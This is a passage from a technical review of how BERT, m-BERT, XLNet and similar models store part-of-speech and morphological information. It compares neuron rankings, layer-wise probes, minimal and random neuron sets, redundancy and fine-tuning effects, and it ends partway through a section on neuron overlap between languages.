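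Neuron 740 in layer 3 responded to sentences in which 91.7% of the words were nouns, compared with 27.7% in all the text. Many of these nouns were names such as *William* and *John*, and the sentences averaged only 3.8 words, so the neuron may respond to names or short titles more than to nouns in general. A neuron in layer 1 responded mainly to short sentences, in which 67.5% of the words were nouns. Neuron 462 in layer 6 responded to sentences in which 29.8% of the words were verbs, about twice the usual share.

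Oba and colleagues also ranked all the neurons by how selective each was for nouns, verbs or adjectives. Neurons in deeper layers tended to be more selective. In a version of BERT with random weights in its 12 transformer layers, depth made no difference, so the trend comes from training.

The two methods measure different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the claim that part of speech lies in the lower layers. LCA selects neurons that together help a probe tag individual words, and a neuron that responds weakly to many tags can be useful for that. Oba and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over whole sentences and looked only at its strongest responses. A neuron that responds to sports reports, for example, would count as selective for nouns if such reports contain many names, even if it does not distinguish nouns from verbs within a sentence.

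## How neuron selection compares with probing whole layers

Most studies of where BERT stores grammatical information train probes on whole layers instead of ranking neurons. For part of speech, these probes do best on BERT's middle layers, while LCA selects neurons from every layer, with somewhat more from the lower ones. These results are compatible because a layer can contain everything a probe needs and still supply few of the neurons that a probe on all the layers selects.

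### A separate probe for each layer

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, trained a separate linear probe on each layer of BERT-base and several other models. Such a probe usually computes its probabilities as LCA's does, but from the 768 numbers of one layer and with weights that belong to that layer alone. The layers never compete, because no probe sees more than one of them. Like Durrani and colleagues, Liu and colleagues used the last sub-word of a split word. They tested the probes on the Penn Treebank and on the English Web Treebank:

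| BERT-base layer | Penn Treebank | English Web Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.99% | 86.77% |
| 1 | 93.80% | 90.58% |
| 2 | 95.76% | 93.72% |
| 3 | 96.08% | 94.30% |
| 4 | 96.57% | 94.58% |
| 5 | 96.68% | 94.93% |
| 6 | 96.95% | 95.15% |
| 7 | 96.92% | 95.12% |
| 8 | 96.80% | 95.21% |
| 9 | 96.68% | 94.94% |
| 10 | 96.54% | 94.51% |
| 11 | 96.40% | 94.31% |
| 12 | 96.09% | 93.86% |

On the Penn Treebank, accuracy rises by seven points from layer 0 to layer 6, and 83% of that rise occurs in the first two transformer layers. Scores from layer 3 to layer 12 are within 0.9 points of each other. Layer 0, where neighbouring words have no influence yet, does about as well as GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, which scored 90.49%.

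The best-scoring layer is a poor guide to where part of speech belongs, because the highest scores are so close. The best layer is 6 on one corpus and 8 on the other, and layer 8 is also the best for CCG supertags, a syntactic task. The CCG probe makes 76% of its total gain by layer 2, so scores in the early layers rise only slightly faster for part of speech than for syntax.

A higher layer can also lose information, or at least make it harder for a linear probe to read. In the 24-layer BERT-large, accuracy on Penn tags falls from 96.73% at layers 13 and 14 to 92.60% at the last layer. Liu and colleagues suggest that, because the vectors have a fixed size, layers specialised for the training task keep less of the general information.

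### Mixing the layers, and adding them one at a time

Tenney and colleagues let one probe use several layers of BERT by averaging them. The probe's input for word i is

h_i = γ Σ_ℓ s^(ℓ) h_i^(ℓ)

where the layer weights s^(ℓ) are positive and sum to one, and γ scales the result. Training sets these weights together with the probe's own. Their centre of gravity, Σ_ℓ ℓ · s^(ℓ), then summarises which layers the probe relies on. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on layers 2, 6 and 10, for example, it is 7.2.

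This mixture is much less flexible than LCA's input. It gives all 768 neurons of a layer the same weight, so it can't give extra weight to a few neurons in each layer. It also adds together neurons with the same index in different layers, such as neuron 300 at layer 5 and neuron 300 at layer 6. For BERT-base, the mixture has 13 layer weights, whereas LCA has a separate weight for every neuron and tag.

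As a second measure, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. The gain from layer ℓ is the difference between two successive scores:

Δ^(ℓ) = Score(layers 0 to ℓ) − Score(layers 0 to ℓ − 1)

The expected layer averages the layer numbers, using the gains as weights:

expected layer = Σ_ℓ≥1 ℓ · Δ^(ℓ) / Σ_ℓ≥1 Δ^(ℓ)

Both measures supported the order of tasks that Tenney and colleagues reported, with part of speech first. They used BERT-large for their main results and found the same general order in BERT-base.

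But the measures give different depths for the information. For many tasks in BERT-large, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shallow statistics, which are enough to guess many of the labels. The largest mixing weights tended to fall on or just after the last layers that still improved the score. This makes sense if those layers retain the information from earlier layers and add what the harder cases need.

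The expected layer also leaves out everything the probe can predict from layer 0, which is 89% of part-of-speech tags. Based on Liu and colleagues' accuracies, the expected layer for Penn tags in BERT-base would be about 1.8 if a probe with several layers always did exactly as well as the best of them alone. Counting the tags already correct at layer 0 would lower it to 0.13.

*Derivational Probing* (2025) restates the formula and interprets the expected layer as the place where information is "predominantly captured". That seems too strong, because the formula counts the layer where accuracy rises but not later layers that contain the same information.

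A different weakness of the mixing weights, noted in *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020), is that training data alone determines them, so they do not indicate which layers matter for new text. They are also sensitive to scale, because a layer with larger activations contributes more to the average at the same weight. The paper compared a Dutch BERT with m-BERT and found that the weights mostly formed smooth curves from layer to layer, although the probe has no information about the layers' order. It concludes that BERT-type models add and remove useful information gradually.

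The depth at which probes settle on a tag varies from word to word. In *china today blacked out a cnn interview*, the probes that Tenney and colleagues trained on BERT-base first tagged *today* as a common noun, then, with more layers, as part of a name, *China Today*. In another sentence, layer 2 was enough to recognise *basque* as part of a proper noun. The order of tasks across layers is therefore an average over many words. Niu, Lu and Penn challenged this order in 2022. According to Li and Subramani, they argued that the pattern is more complicated than depth alone can explain.

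### When two layers carry the same signal

These methods can give different answers about the same network. Suppose one neuron at layer 5 has an activation of 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, and nothing in the layers below separates them. Layer 6 rescales the same coordinate to 1.25 and −1.25, and no other neuron is informative. Suppose also that a probe on both layers needs a total contribution of 1 to recognise a plural, so its two weights must satisfy w₅ + 1.25 w₆ = 1.

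| Measurement | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a separate probe | 100% | 100% |
| Gain when layers are added in order | 50 points | 0 points |
| Weight with an L1 penalty only | 0 | 0.80 |
| Weight with an L2 penalty only | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Weight with λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

Separate probes show that grammatical number can be predicted from either layer 5 or layer 6 alone. Adding the layers in order attributes all of the information to layer 5, where it first appears. A probe with an L1 penalty selects neurons only from layer 6, whose larger activations need smaller weights. Counting the selected neurons would therefore place grammatical number at layer 6 and leave out layer 5.

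The last row uses the penalties that LCA's search selected for part of speech in BERT. At these settings, the L2 penalty keeps both neurons in use. The L1 penalty has more influence when weights are small, as they may well be when thousands of neurons contribute to the prediction. If the two neurons had to contribute only 0.02 instead of 1, their weights would be about 0.002 and 0.015, so the neuron at layer 6 would rank far higher.

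BERT's layers seem to repeat much of each other's information about part of speech. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a learned mixture of all 13 layers reached 97.02% accuracy on Penn tags, only 0.07 points more than layer 6 alone. Durrani and colleagues' regularised probe reached 96.04% with all 9,984 neurons, slightly less than Liu and colleagues got from a single layer, though the two probes differed in penalties and training. Neurons from many layers can therefore appear in a ranking without each layer adding new information.

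A layer that does badly by itself can also be useful in combination with others. Layer 0 has the least accurate part-of-speech probe, yet it is the leading layer for adjectives in BERT's neuron rankings. There, neurons from higher layers can supply the context it lacks.

Unlike whole-layer probes, neuron selection measures whether grammatical properties align with BERT's individual neurons. Suppose the sum of two neurons' activations indicates grammatical number, but neither neuron does so reliably alone. Rotating the axes of the layer's 768-dimensional space could put the whole signal into one coordinate. A linear probe with no penalty on its weights would be just as accurate after the rotation, because its weights can be rotated to match. A neuron ranking would change, because one coordinate would now carry the signal that was spread across two.

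### The first layer of Transformer-ELMo

Durrani and colleagues argue that their method, LCA, is more precise than probing each layer separately because it compares all the layers within one classifier. Their main example is Transformer-ELMo, a version of ELMo with six transformer layers above a layer 0 that represents each word from its characters. Liu and colleagues' probes of layers 1, 2 and 3 score 97.09%, 96.93% and 96.97% on Penn tags. Durrani and colleagues say that such close scores can't justify the claim that layer 1 is the main place for part of speech. They think LCA does justify it, because it selects most of its neurons from that layer.

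The neuron counts separate the layers more clearly than the accuracies do. But a probe on layer 2 gets almost 97% of the tags right without using any neuron from layer 1, so the information is not confined to layer 1. In a test set of 47,000 words, roughly the size of the one Durrani and colleagues used, a probe on layer 1 would tag only about 75 more words correctly than a probe on layer 2. On the English Web Treebank, layer 2 has the highest accuracy instead, at 95.13%, followed by layer 1 at 94.78% and layer 3 at 94.74%.

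The classifier's preference for layer 1 could mean that single neurons there indicate tags more directly, while layers 2 and 3 spread the same information over many neurons. That would be a real difference between the layers, which probing each layer separately would miss. But layer 1 might simply have larger activations, which the penalties favour, or its neurons might have fit the training data slightly better than near-copies in the other layers.

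Two changes to the experiment would help tell these apart. Giving all neurons the same spread before training, as Blicharz and Grunwald did, would remove the effect of scale. Leaving out layer 1 would show how much the results depend on it. Since layer 2 does so well alone, neurons selected from the other layers would probably give almost the same accuracy.

Neuron selection and whole-layer probing agree when one layer has a clearer advantage. In the original ELMo, probing gives 97.26% accuracy on Penn tags for layer 1 and 96.45% for layer 2, and LCA also selects most of its neurons from layer 1. Durrani and colleagues note that this fits the results of Voita and Titov (2020), who calculated how many bits it takes to describe the tags given a layer's vectors and found that it takes the fewest with layer 1.

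In BERT, neuron counts may show a difference between part-of-speech and semantic tagging that probing each layer separately misses. Liu and colleagues found that layer 6 was the best layer for both Penn tags and semantic tags. LCA, which makes the layers compete, selects most of its semantic neurons from layers 4 to 7, but its part-of-speech neurons lean towards the lower layers. That lean is slight and could be an artefact.

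### Word identity and inflection at every depth

Li and Subramani separated two kinds of information that a part-of-speech probe can use. They trained one set of probes to predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and another to predict its lexeme, the base word that *walk* and *walked* share. The English data consist of nouns, verbs and adjectives within sentences.

For BERT-base, the linear probes gave the results below. The control columns give the accuracy on random labels, which is the real accuracy minus the selectivity that Li and Subramani report:

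| Depth in BERT-base | Inflection | Inflection control | Lexeme | Lexeme control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.4% | 58.6% | 85.8% | 76.4% |
| 25% | 97.1% | 48.5% | 77.3% | 64.1% |
| 50% | 97.7% | 42.1% | 66.5% | 53.1% |
| 75% | 96.6% | 37.0% | 56.4% | 45.0% |
| 100% | 95.1% | 34.2% | 50.7% | 40.6% |

Inflection, like part of speech, is easiest to predict from the middle layers, while the lexeme becomes steadily harder to predict in higher layers. Much of the information about the lexeme is still present in the upper layers, but a linear probe can't fully use it. At the last layer, a probe with a hidden layer identified 62.9% of lexemes, 12 points more than a linear probe.

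These results help explain why LCA finds so many suffix neurons in the first two layers, although inflection can still be read from higher layers. A probe on the lower layers can also succeed by memorising words and their usual endings, and the control columns show that this is much harder in higher layers. Some of the neurons LCA selects in the lower layers may therefore identify words instead of grammatical properties.

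Li and Subramani conclude from the low selectivity of the lexeme probes (9 to 13 points in BERT-base) that surface correlations account for most of the lexeme accuracy. But a lexeme is largely a matter of word identity, so a good lexeme probe should also do well when word forms are given random labels. The forms *walk* and *walked* share a label in the lexeme task but not necessarily in the control task, so selectivity may mostly reflect how well the vectors group different forms of one word. Li and Subramani also caution that lexeme prediction has far more classes, which could account for part of its decline relative to inflection.

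In other languages, inflection is sometimes harder to decode at the input. Li and Subramani tested BERT only on English, but their German tests included mT5-base, a multilingual encoder-decoder model. Linear probes on mT5-base were 81.1% accurate on German inflection at the input, 95.6% at three quarters of the depth and 91.6% at the end. One reason may be that the case or number of many German forms is ambiguous without the surrounding words.

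A larger study of m-BERT and XLM-R also suggests that context matters. According to Li and Subramani, Ács and colleagues (2024) assembled 247 morphological tasks in 42 languages and found that both models strongly encode the properties tested. The words before the target word were more informative than those after it. Layer 0 cannot contain that context, even if many suffix neurons are found there by ranking.

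### Closed-class words in the geometry of a layer

Other recent studies look for grammar in the arrangement of word vectors without using a probe. In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) measured intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of independent variables needed to describe how vectors vary around a given point. For example, a curved sheet has an intrinsic dimension of two, even in a space of 768 dimensions. They examined ModernBERT (a newer model of BERT's type), another encoder and two text-generating models on 539 long English documents.

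They estimated this dimension separately for each part of speech at each layer. It generally peaked in earlier layers for closed-class words than for open-class words, and declined sooner. In ModernBERT, the values for closed-class words stayed on a broad plateau in the middle layers before those for open-class words peaked, and the value for determiners then dropped sharply at layer 16. Vallisa and colleagues suggest that a determiner's representation first expands to allow for the constructions the determiner might be part of, then contracts once the context makes clear which one it is.

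They also measured how much a word's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. A linear classifier using only these changes and the intrinsic dimensions, combined over all four models, distinguished function words (determiners, pronouns and prepositions) from content words with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 59.3% when the features were shuffled. For seven separate parts of speech, its accuracy was 52.9%, compared with 17.1% for shuffled features.

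If BERT behaves like these models, naming a single best layer for part of speech hides differences in how the representations of different kinds of words change across layers. The study cannot identify neurons, though, because it measures intrinsic dimension, which depends on the distances between vectors. Rotating a layer's axes changes which neurons carry which information but does not change those distances.

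Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, found a related pattern in BERT. They call a word a repelling magnet if vectors pointing in a similar direction to its own tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be long. In the early layers of BERT and four text-generating models, function words were overwhelmingly repelling magnets. The correlation between a word's magnet strength and whether it was a content or function word reached 0.8, then declined in deeper layers.

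Another experiment tested whether these words matter to a version of BERT trained further for part-of-speech tagging. Replacing the vectors of strong repelling magnets with zeros in the early layers cut tagging accuracy from 91% to below 10% but largely spared tasks that depend on meaning. This result is stronger evidence for the role of the early layers than a probe's accuracy, because the experiment changes the network's computation. But it zeroes all 768 neurons of the chosen words at once, so it cannot show which of them tagging depended on.

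## How few neurons are enough, and how many other sets would do

A few hundred of BERT's 9,984 neurons are enough to tag parts of speech about as well as all of them. A few hundred neurons picked at random do almost as well, so the small number needed doesn't show that the information is localised.

### The smallest sufficient sets

To find a minimal neuron set, Durrani and colleagues first train a probe on all the neurons, which provides a target accuracy and the LCA ranking. They then train a new probe on the top 1% of the ranking, another on the top 2%, and so on, until accuracy comes within a chosen margin of the target. In 2020, Durrani and colleagues reported sets for a margin of half a point and for a looser one of two points. The numbers in brackets are the neurons kept in BERT:

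| Task | Tags | All neurons | Half-point margin | Two-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 44 | 96.04% | 95.86% (400) | 93.70% (250) |
| Semantic tags | 73 | 92.09% | 92.12% (400) | 91.44% (250) |
| Chunking | 22 | 95.01% | 94.99% (1,000) | 93.53% (600) |
| CCG supertags | 1,272 | 92.16% | 92.36% (1,500) | 91.73% (698) |

These sizes are rough. The 250 part-of-speech neurons lose 2.34 points, slightly more than the margin allows, while the 698 CCG neurons lose 0.43 and would have met the stricter margin too. The search probably checked the margin on different text from the final test. In 2023, Durrani and colleagues kept 499 neurons (5%) for part of speech, even though they allowed a margin of one point, which should give a smaller set than a margin of half a point.

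Durrani and colleagues conclude that syntax needs more neurons than part of speech. Chunking needed 10% of the network and CCG 15%, while part of speech needed 4% or 5%. The number of tags can't be the main reason, because chunking has the fewest. But the chunking probe had only 8,881 training sentences, compared with 36,557 for part of speech. With less data, the ranking of neurons is probably less reliable, so more of the top-ranked neurons may be needed to include enough good ones.

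*How Do BERT Embeddings Organize Linguistic Knowledge?* (Puccetti, Miaschi and Dell'Orletta, 2021) found a similar difference for whole sentences. It used linear regression with an L1 penalty to predict 68 numerical properties of a sentence, such as its share of nouns or the depth of its syntactic tree, from one 768-number vector per sentence, and counted the neurons with nonzero weights. The regressions kept fewer neurons for properties based on part-of-speech tags than for properties of the whole tree. However, the regressions that predicted best also tended to keep the most neurons, so a low count can mean that a property is hard to predict, not that it is localised.

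### What the smaller probe can still memorise

A probe on 400 neurons has much less room to memorise words. For part of speech, selectivity rises from 14.45 points with all neurons to 31.68 with the selected 400, which gives these accuracies on the random tags:

all neurons: 96.04 − 14.45 = 81.59%

400 neurons: 95.86 − 31.68 = 64.18%

The smaller probe is 0.2 points less accurate than the full probe on the real tags and 17 points less accurate on the random ones, so the full probe's extra ability to memorise added almost nothing to its accuracy on the real tags.

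Durrani and colleagues also take the higher selectivity as a sign that their method selects the right neurons. The evidence for this is weaker, because a probe with 400 inputs has 17,600 weights instead of 439,296, so it would be less able to memorise whichever 400 neurons it used. Testing 400 random neurons would show how much of the improvement in selectivity comes from the ranking.

The smaller probe still gets nearly two thirds of the random tags right. About a hundred very common words make up roughly half of ordinary English text, so a probe can get many tags right by recognising those words. For CCG, even a probe on the selected neurons gets 77.30% of the random tags right, compared with 84.83% for one on all neurons.

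### Thirty-five neurons in m-BERT, ten in fastText

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used the Gaussian probe to count the neurons needed for each attribute separately in the final layer of m-BERT. The average over 36 languages was about 35 of the 768 neurons per attribute, compared with about 10 dimensions in fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector.

With only two dimensions, fastText reached a normalised mutual information of 0.306, roughly twice m-BERT's score, although m-BERT was ahead in the Indic languages. With 50 dimensions, the gap shrank to 0.053, and m-BERT did better than fastText on animacy, gender and number. FastText gained little after the tenth dimension, and for some attributes its best two dimensions gave half the information of its best 50. M-BERT kept improving substantially from 2 neurons to 10 and from 10 to 50.

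One reason for the difference may be that fastText builds a word's vector from its character sequences, so an ending such as *-ed* contributes directly. M-BERT's final layer also has to represent the context and help predict masked words. The difference is smaller as a share of each vector, since 10 is 3.3% of fastText's 300 dimensions and 35 is 4.6% of m-BERT's 768.

The figure of 35 also depends on the method. The search stopped at 50 neurons, so it could not have identified an attribute that needs more. The Gaussian probe's estimates tend to get worse as neurons are added, which can make the curve flatten early. When Stańczak and colleagues trained new linear probes on random sets of m-BERT neurons, the score more than doubled between 50 neurons and 500.

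The 400 neurons for part of speech and the 35 for a morphological attribute are not directly comparable. The 400 come from all 13 layers and distinguish 44 tags at once, while the 35 come from one layer and distinguish the few values of one attribute. The stopping rules also differ. Durrani and colleagues required almost the full accuracy of a linear probe, whereas Torroba Hennigen and colleagues looked for the point where more neurons add little information. Their greedy search, unlike LCA's ranking, also avoids picking neurons that carry the same information.

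### Closed-class and open-class tags

Within the minimal set for part of speech, some tags take far more neurons than others. Durrani and colleagues found that closed-class tags such as determiners and numbers take as few as 10 neurons, while nouns and verbs take many more. In 2020, Durrani and colleagues had reported few neurons for interjections and for the word *to*, which has its own Penn tag, and many for plural proper nouns such as *Americans*. In M-BERT, determiners and conjunctions likewise took fewer neurons than nouns and verbs in English, German and French.

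The 2023 article attributes this to the more varied contexts in which open-class words occur. Word form may matter more than class size. Interjections are usually considered an open class, and there is no limit to the numbers one can write, yet both take few neurons. As with *to* and *the*, their form alone nearly always identifies the tag. The 2020 paper comes closer to this explanation when it describes the localised tags as those of "functional or unambiguous words". Rarity could also matter for interjections, which seldom occur in newspaper text, because the penalties may leave a tag with few examples only a few sizeable weights.

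A count of 10 means that the probe's weights for determiners are concentrated in 10 neurons. It doesn't measure how many neurons it takes to recognise a determiner. Showing that these 10 are enough would require training a probe on them alone.

The neurons counted for different tags also overlap, because one neuron can have large weights for several tags. For example, a neuron that is high for nouns and low for verbs helps identify both. In the 2020 experiments, BERT and XLNet both needed 400 neurons for part of speech, but the groups for individual tags were much smaller in XLNet than in BERT. Durrani and colleagues infer that XLNet's neurons are more exclusive to particular tags.

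### Probes retrained on random and bottom neurons

If part of speech were localised in the 499 selected neurons, a probe without them should do badly. Besides the probe on 499 random neurons, Durrani and colleagues trained one in 2023 on the 499 at the bottom of the ranking. The table converts the accuracies into errors:

| Neurons in BERT | Tags correct | Errors per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| All 9,984 | 96.16% | 38 |
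| Top 499 | 95.92% | 41 |
| Random 499 | 94.12% | 59 |
| Bottom 499 | 93.20% | 68 |

The ranking matters. The random set produces 44% more errors than the top set, and the bottom set 67% more. But even the bottom neurons carry a good deal of information, including some about context. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a probe on all 768 neurons of layer 0, where context has no influence, made about 100 errors per 1,000 words.

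BERT's neurons could be divided at random into 20 separate sets of 499. Judging by the result for randomly chosen neurons, a probe on any one of these sets would get roughly 94% of the tags right. The top set is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and it would have to be both to justify calling the information localised.

The ranking matters even less in m-BERT. For the news text labelled by an automatic tagger, the results were:

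| Model and language | All neurons | Top 5% | Random 5% | Bottom 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, English | 94.82% | 94.52% | 93.96% | 93.52% |
| m-BERT, English | 94.48% | 94.60% | 94.55% | 94.48% |
| m-BERT, German | 93.50% | 93.42% | 93.30% | 93.01% |
| m-BERT, French | 95.84% | 95.59% | 95.31% | 95.04% |

In English, the bottom 5% of m-BERT's neurons do exactly as well as the whole network. Mistakes by the automatic tagger may hide some differences between sets, because they limit how high any set can score. The differences are clearer on a harder task, identifying the grammatical relation between two English words. With 15% of the neurons in each set, m-BERT's top set scores 91.52% on this task, a random set 91.10% and the bottom set 88.00%.

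### Why zeroing gave such different results

A probe retrained on about 500 random neurons gets 94.12% of tags right. In the 20% zeroing test, about 2,000 random neurons got only 28.45% right, because the earlier probe's weights worked only when all the inputs were present.

A probe can fail when neurons are set to zero even if the remaining ones still carry the information, so only retraining can show whether the information is confined to the top set. Suppose ten neurons all have an activation of 2 for plural nouns and 1 for singular ones. A probe multiplies each activation by 0.1, adds the products, subtracts 1.5, and classifies the noun as plural if the result is positive. With all ten neurons, the result is 0.5 for plurals and −0.5 for singulars, so the probe is always correct. With eight neurons set to zero, the result is −1.1 for plurals and −1.3 for singulars, so the probe classifies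 every noun as singular. A new probe that uses just one of the ten neurons, with a weight of 1 and the same constant, is always correct.

### Neurons that resemble each other

One likely reason so many sets work is that neurons repeat each other's activations. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) recorded the activations of all 9,984 neurons on about 44,000 words and calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons. They grouped neurons with strong positive or negative correlations, kept one at random from each group, and trained new probes on the neurons they kept. This let them discard 85% of the neurons in BERT and 92% in XLNet without lowering average accuracy over their language tasks.

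The 85% figure overstates how many neurons are near-copies, because the setting that produced it let neurons share a group with an average correlation of only about 0.3. The experiment also needs a comparison with 15% of neurons chosen without any grouping, since random sets a third of that size already do well at part-of-speech tagging.

With a stricter setting, which required correlations of about 0.7, about 95% of the groups lay within a single layer or in adjacent layers. That fits BERT's design, in which each layer adds to the vector it receives. However, the percentage may include groups of one neuron, which necessarily lie in a single layer. Dalvi and colleagues also compared whole layers and found that neighbouring layers are very similar, except for layers 11 and 12.

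Neurons within a layer also seem able to replace each other. Puccetti and colleagues found that the number of selected neurons changes little from one layer to the next, but the selection itself changes considerably. They conclude that the information is "not localized", since the regression has some freedom in choosing neurons. Copies of the same coordinate in neighbouring layers are probably not the whole explanation, because a probe trained separately on each layer should then keep picking the same coordinates.

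Across the 68 properties and 12 layers, the regressions kept neuron 308 far more often than the average neuron. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that it is relevant to almost all the properties they tested. An L1 penalty favours neurons with large activations, so an unusual scale could also explain why the regressions kept it so often.

### Signals spread over many coordinates

Random sets can work even without near-copies. Grammatical number may correspond to a direction in the 768-dimensional space that does not line up with any coordinate. Suppose that plural and singular nouns are equally common and that their average vectors differ by the same small amount in every coordinate, about 0.29 standard deviations. Suppose also that the coordinates otherwise vary independently, following Gaussians. The best probe on k coordinates then has an accuracy of

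Φ(4 √(k / 768))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

| Coordinates used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 48 | 84.1% |
| 192 | 97.7% |
| 768 | 99.997% |

In this example, any 192 coordinates give 97.7%, so ranking them would not identify a better set. Yet the correlation between two coordinates is only 0.02, so grouping them by correlation would reveal no redundancy. BERT's coordinates are less uniform, since its top neurons beat random ones. But the example shows that a small set can be enough even when the signal is spread evenly over the whole layer.

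A neuron may also help represent many features at once. Gurnee and colleagues study this as superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They found three feed-forward units in one layer of a Pythia model that responded to *social security* and also to many unrelated phrases. No single unit identified the phrase, but the sum of the three separated it almost perfectly from all the other word combinations in the study. If BERT's layer outputs work in a similar way, a neuron that helps to recognise nouns may also help represent many features unrelated to nouns.

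Superposition differs from misaligned directions. A layer with fewer features than dimensions would not need superposition, but its features could still point in directions that mix many coordinates. A probe could need 400 neurons in either case, so the count doesn't distinguish them. Gurnee and colleagues add a third possibility, that the label is a combination of simpler features. "Noun" might be the union of separate signals for people, places and objects. Then different neurons would respond to different nouns, whereas under superposition the neurons should respond together.

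The network's categories may also differ from those grammarians use. In the largest Pythia model studied, with 6.9 billion parameters, one feed-forward unit responded to all passive verbs but also to prepositions next to them. Another responded to most verbs but not to passive ones. A probe for verbs would need several such units even if each had a consistent role of its own.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether individual feed-forward units in Pythia have any special status. They compared the best 50 units for a compound word with the best 50 random combinations of units, and the single units predicted better. A similar test for BERT would be to rotate each layer randomly and then run LCA. If 400 rotated coordinates did as well as the original 400, the small set would be evidence of how many dimensions are needed, but little evidence about BERT's neurons.

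### Redundancy in other networks and after dropout

Random subsets also work well in other kinds of networks. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) found that in image-recognition networks, many random sets of a layer's neurons perform about as well as the whole layer, though the size of the effect depends on the network's training and the task. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that keeping random dimensions of a text's vector worked about as well as keeping the first ones. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites 2025 work by Takeshita and colleagues in which randomly removing up to half of the dimensions did little harm to search and classification. These studies don't concern grammar, but they make it seem less likely that BERT's redundancy is peculiar to part-of-speech tagging.

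One suspected cause is dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training so that a network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Fukuhata and Kano (2025), in *Few Dimensions are Enough*, tested this while fine-tuning BERT-base (training it further) for each of eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. After fine-tuning with all 768 final-layer coordinates of the [CLS] token, they kept only two or three and measured the accuracy again.

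For judging whether a film review is positive, the pair of neurons that did best on validation data scored 94.2% on the test data, compared with 94.8% for all 768 neurons. Good sets were also easy to find, as the best of just 75 random triples scored 94.3%. On the hardest task, deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another or contradicts it, the score fell from 83.2% with all the neurons to 75.1% with the best pair.

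On one task, Fukuhata and Kano repeated the fine-tuning without dropout and found slightly fewer good pairs but about the same redundancy. This doesn't rule out dropout as a cause, because BERT's original training had already used it. The result also doesn't mean that two neurons can hold a word's part of speech, because fine-tuning had changed the whole network to produce one decision per sentence, which BERT could easily copy into many coordinates.

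### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning leaves BERT's redundancy for part of speech almost intact but destroys much of XLNet's. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, fine-tuned BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on six GLUE tasks and then trained new part-of-speech probes on the top and bottom 5% of neurons. The 2023 article by Durrani and colleagues gives these results for four of the tasks:

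| Fine-tuned on | BERT, top | BERT, bottom | XLNet, top | XLNet, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.92% | 93.20% | 96.49% | 91.20% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 95.91% | 93.13% | 95.24% | 78.83% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 95.81% | 93.03% | 94.93% | 41.13% |
| Sentiment (SST) | 95.92% | 93.38% | 95.02% | 35.22% |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 96.09% | 93.47% | 94.71% | 10.39% |

After training on QNLI, in which a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, XLNet's bottom neurons are useless for tagging. Always guessing "singular noun" would get about 13% of Penn tags right. But XLNet's top neurons lose less than two points of accuracy. RoBERTa falls between the other two models, and the tagging accuracy of its bottom neurons drops from 93.21% to 60.43% after sentiment training.

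The 2021 paper reports higher scores for BERT's bottom neurons, 94.9% before fine-tuning and 93.9% to 94.8% afterwards. Both papers give the same figures for XLNet, so the discrepancy affects how redundant BERT appears but not the contrast between the models.

Durrani and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the models store information. In their view, each BERT neuron serves many properties and the neurons overlap a great deal, so fine-tuning can change some without erasing grammatical information. XLNet's neurons are more specialised, and fine-tuning can overwrite those that aren't useful for the new task.

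The depth of the neurons may explain much of the difference. Probes on whole layers showed that BERT keeps grammatical information up to about layer 9 after most fine-tuning tasks, while XLNet and RoBERTa start to lose it around layer 5. XLNet's top part-of-speech neurons lie mainly in the lower layers, so its bottom set may consist largely of neurons from the layers that fine-tuning changed most. If so, its collapse reflects the loss of grammatical information in the upper layers more than the specialisation of individual neurons. Comparing top and bottom neurons within the same layer would separate the two explanations.

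## Whether languages share morphology neurons in multilingual BERT

m-BERT has only 768 neurons per layer for all its languages, so it might use the same neurons to mark plural in English *cats*, French *chats* and Spanish *gatos*. Its part-of-speech neurons are distributed similarly across layers in English, German and French, but the neurons themselves could still differ between languages.

In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) suggested that shared morphology neurons could explain why multilingual models transfer so well between languages. For example, researchers can train m-BERT further on a task in English and then use it for the same task in another language. Many had attributed this transfer to sub-words that related languages share. Shared neurons could help even where two languages have no words in common.

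### How much overlap chance produces

To test whether two languages share morphology neurons, researchers rank the neurons separately for each language and count how many appear at the top of both lists. Two random sets of k neurons from a layer of n share k²/n on average. Each m-BERT layer has 768 neurons, so the average is 3.3 for sets of 50 and 13.0 for sets of 100.

The probability that two random sets of 50 share exactly m neurons is

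P(m) = C(50, m) · C(718, 50 − m) / C(768, 50)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up these probabilities shows how surprising an overlap is:

| Shared neurons | Probability of at least this many by chance |
|---|---|
| 7 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 0.08% |
| 12 | 0.003% |

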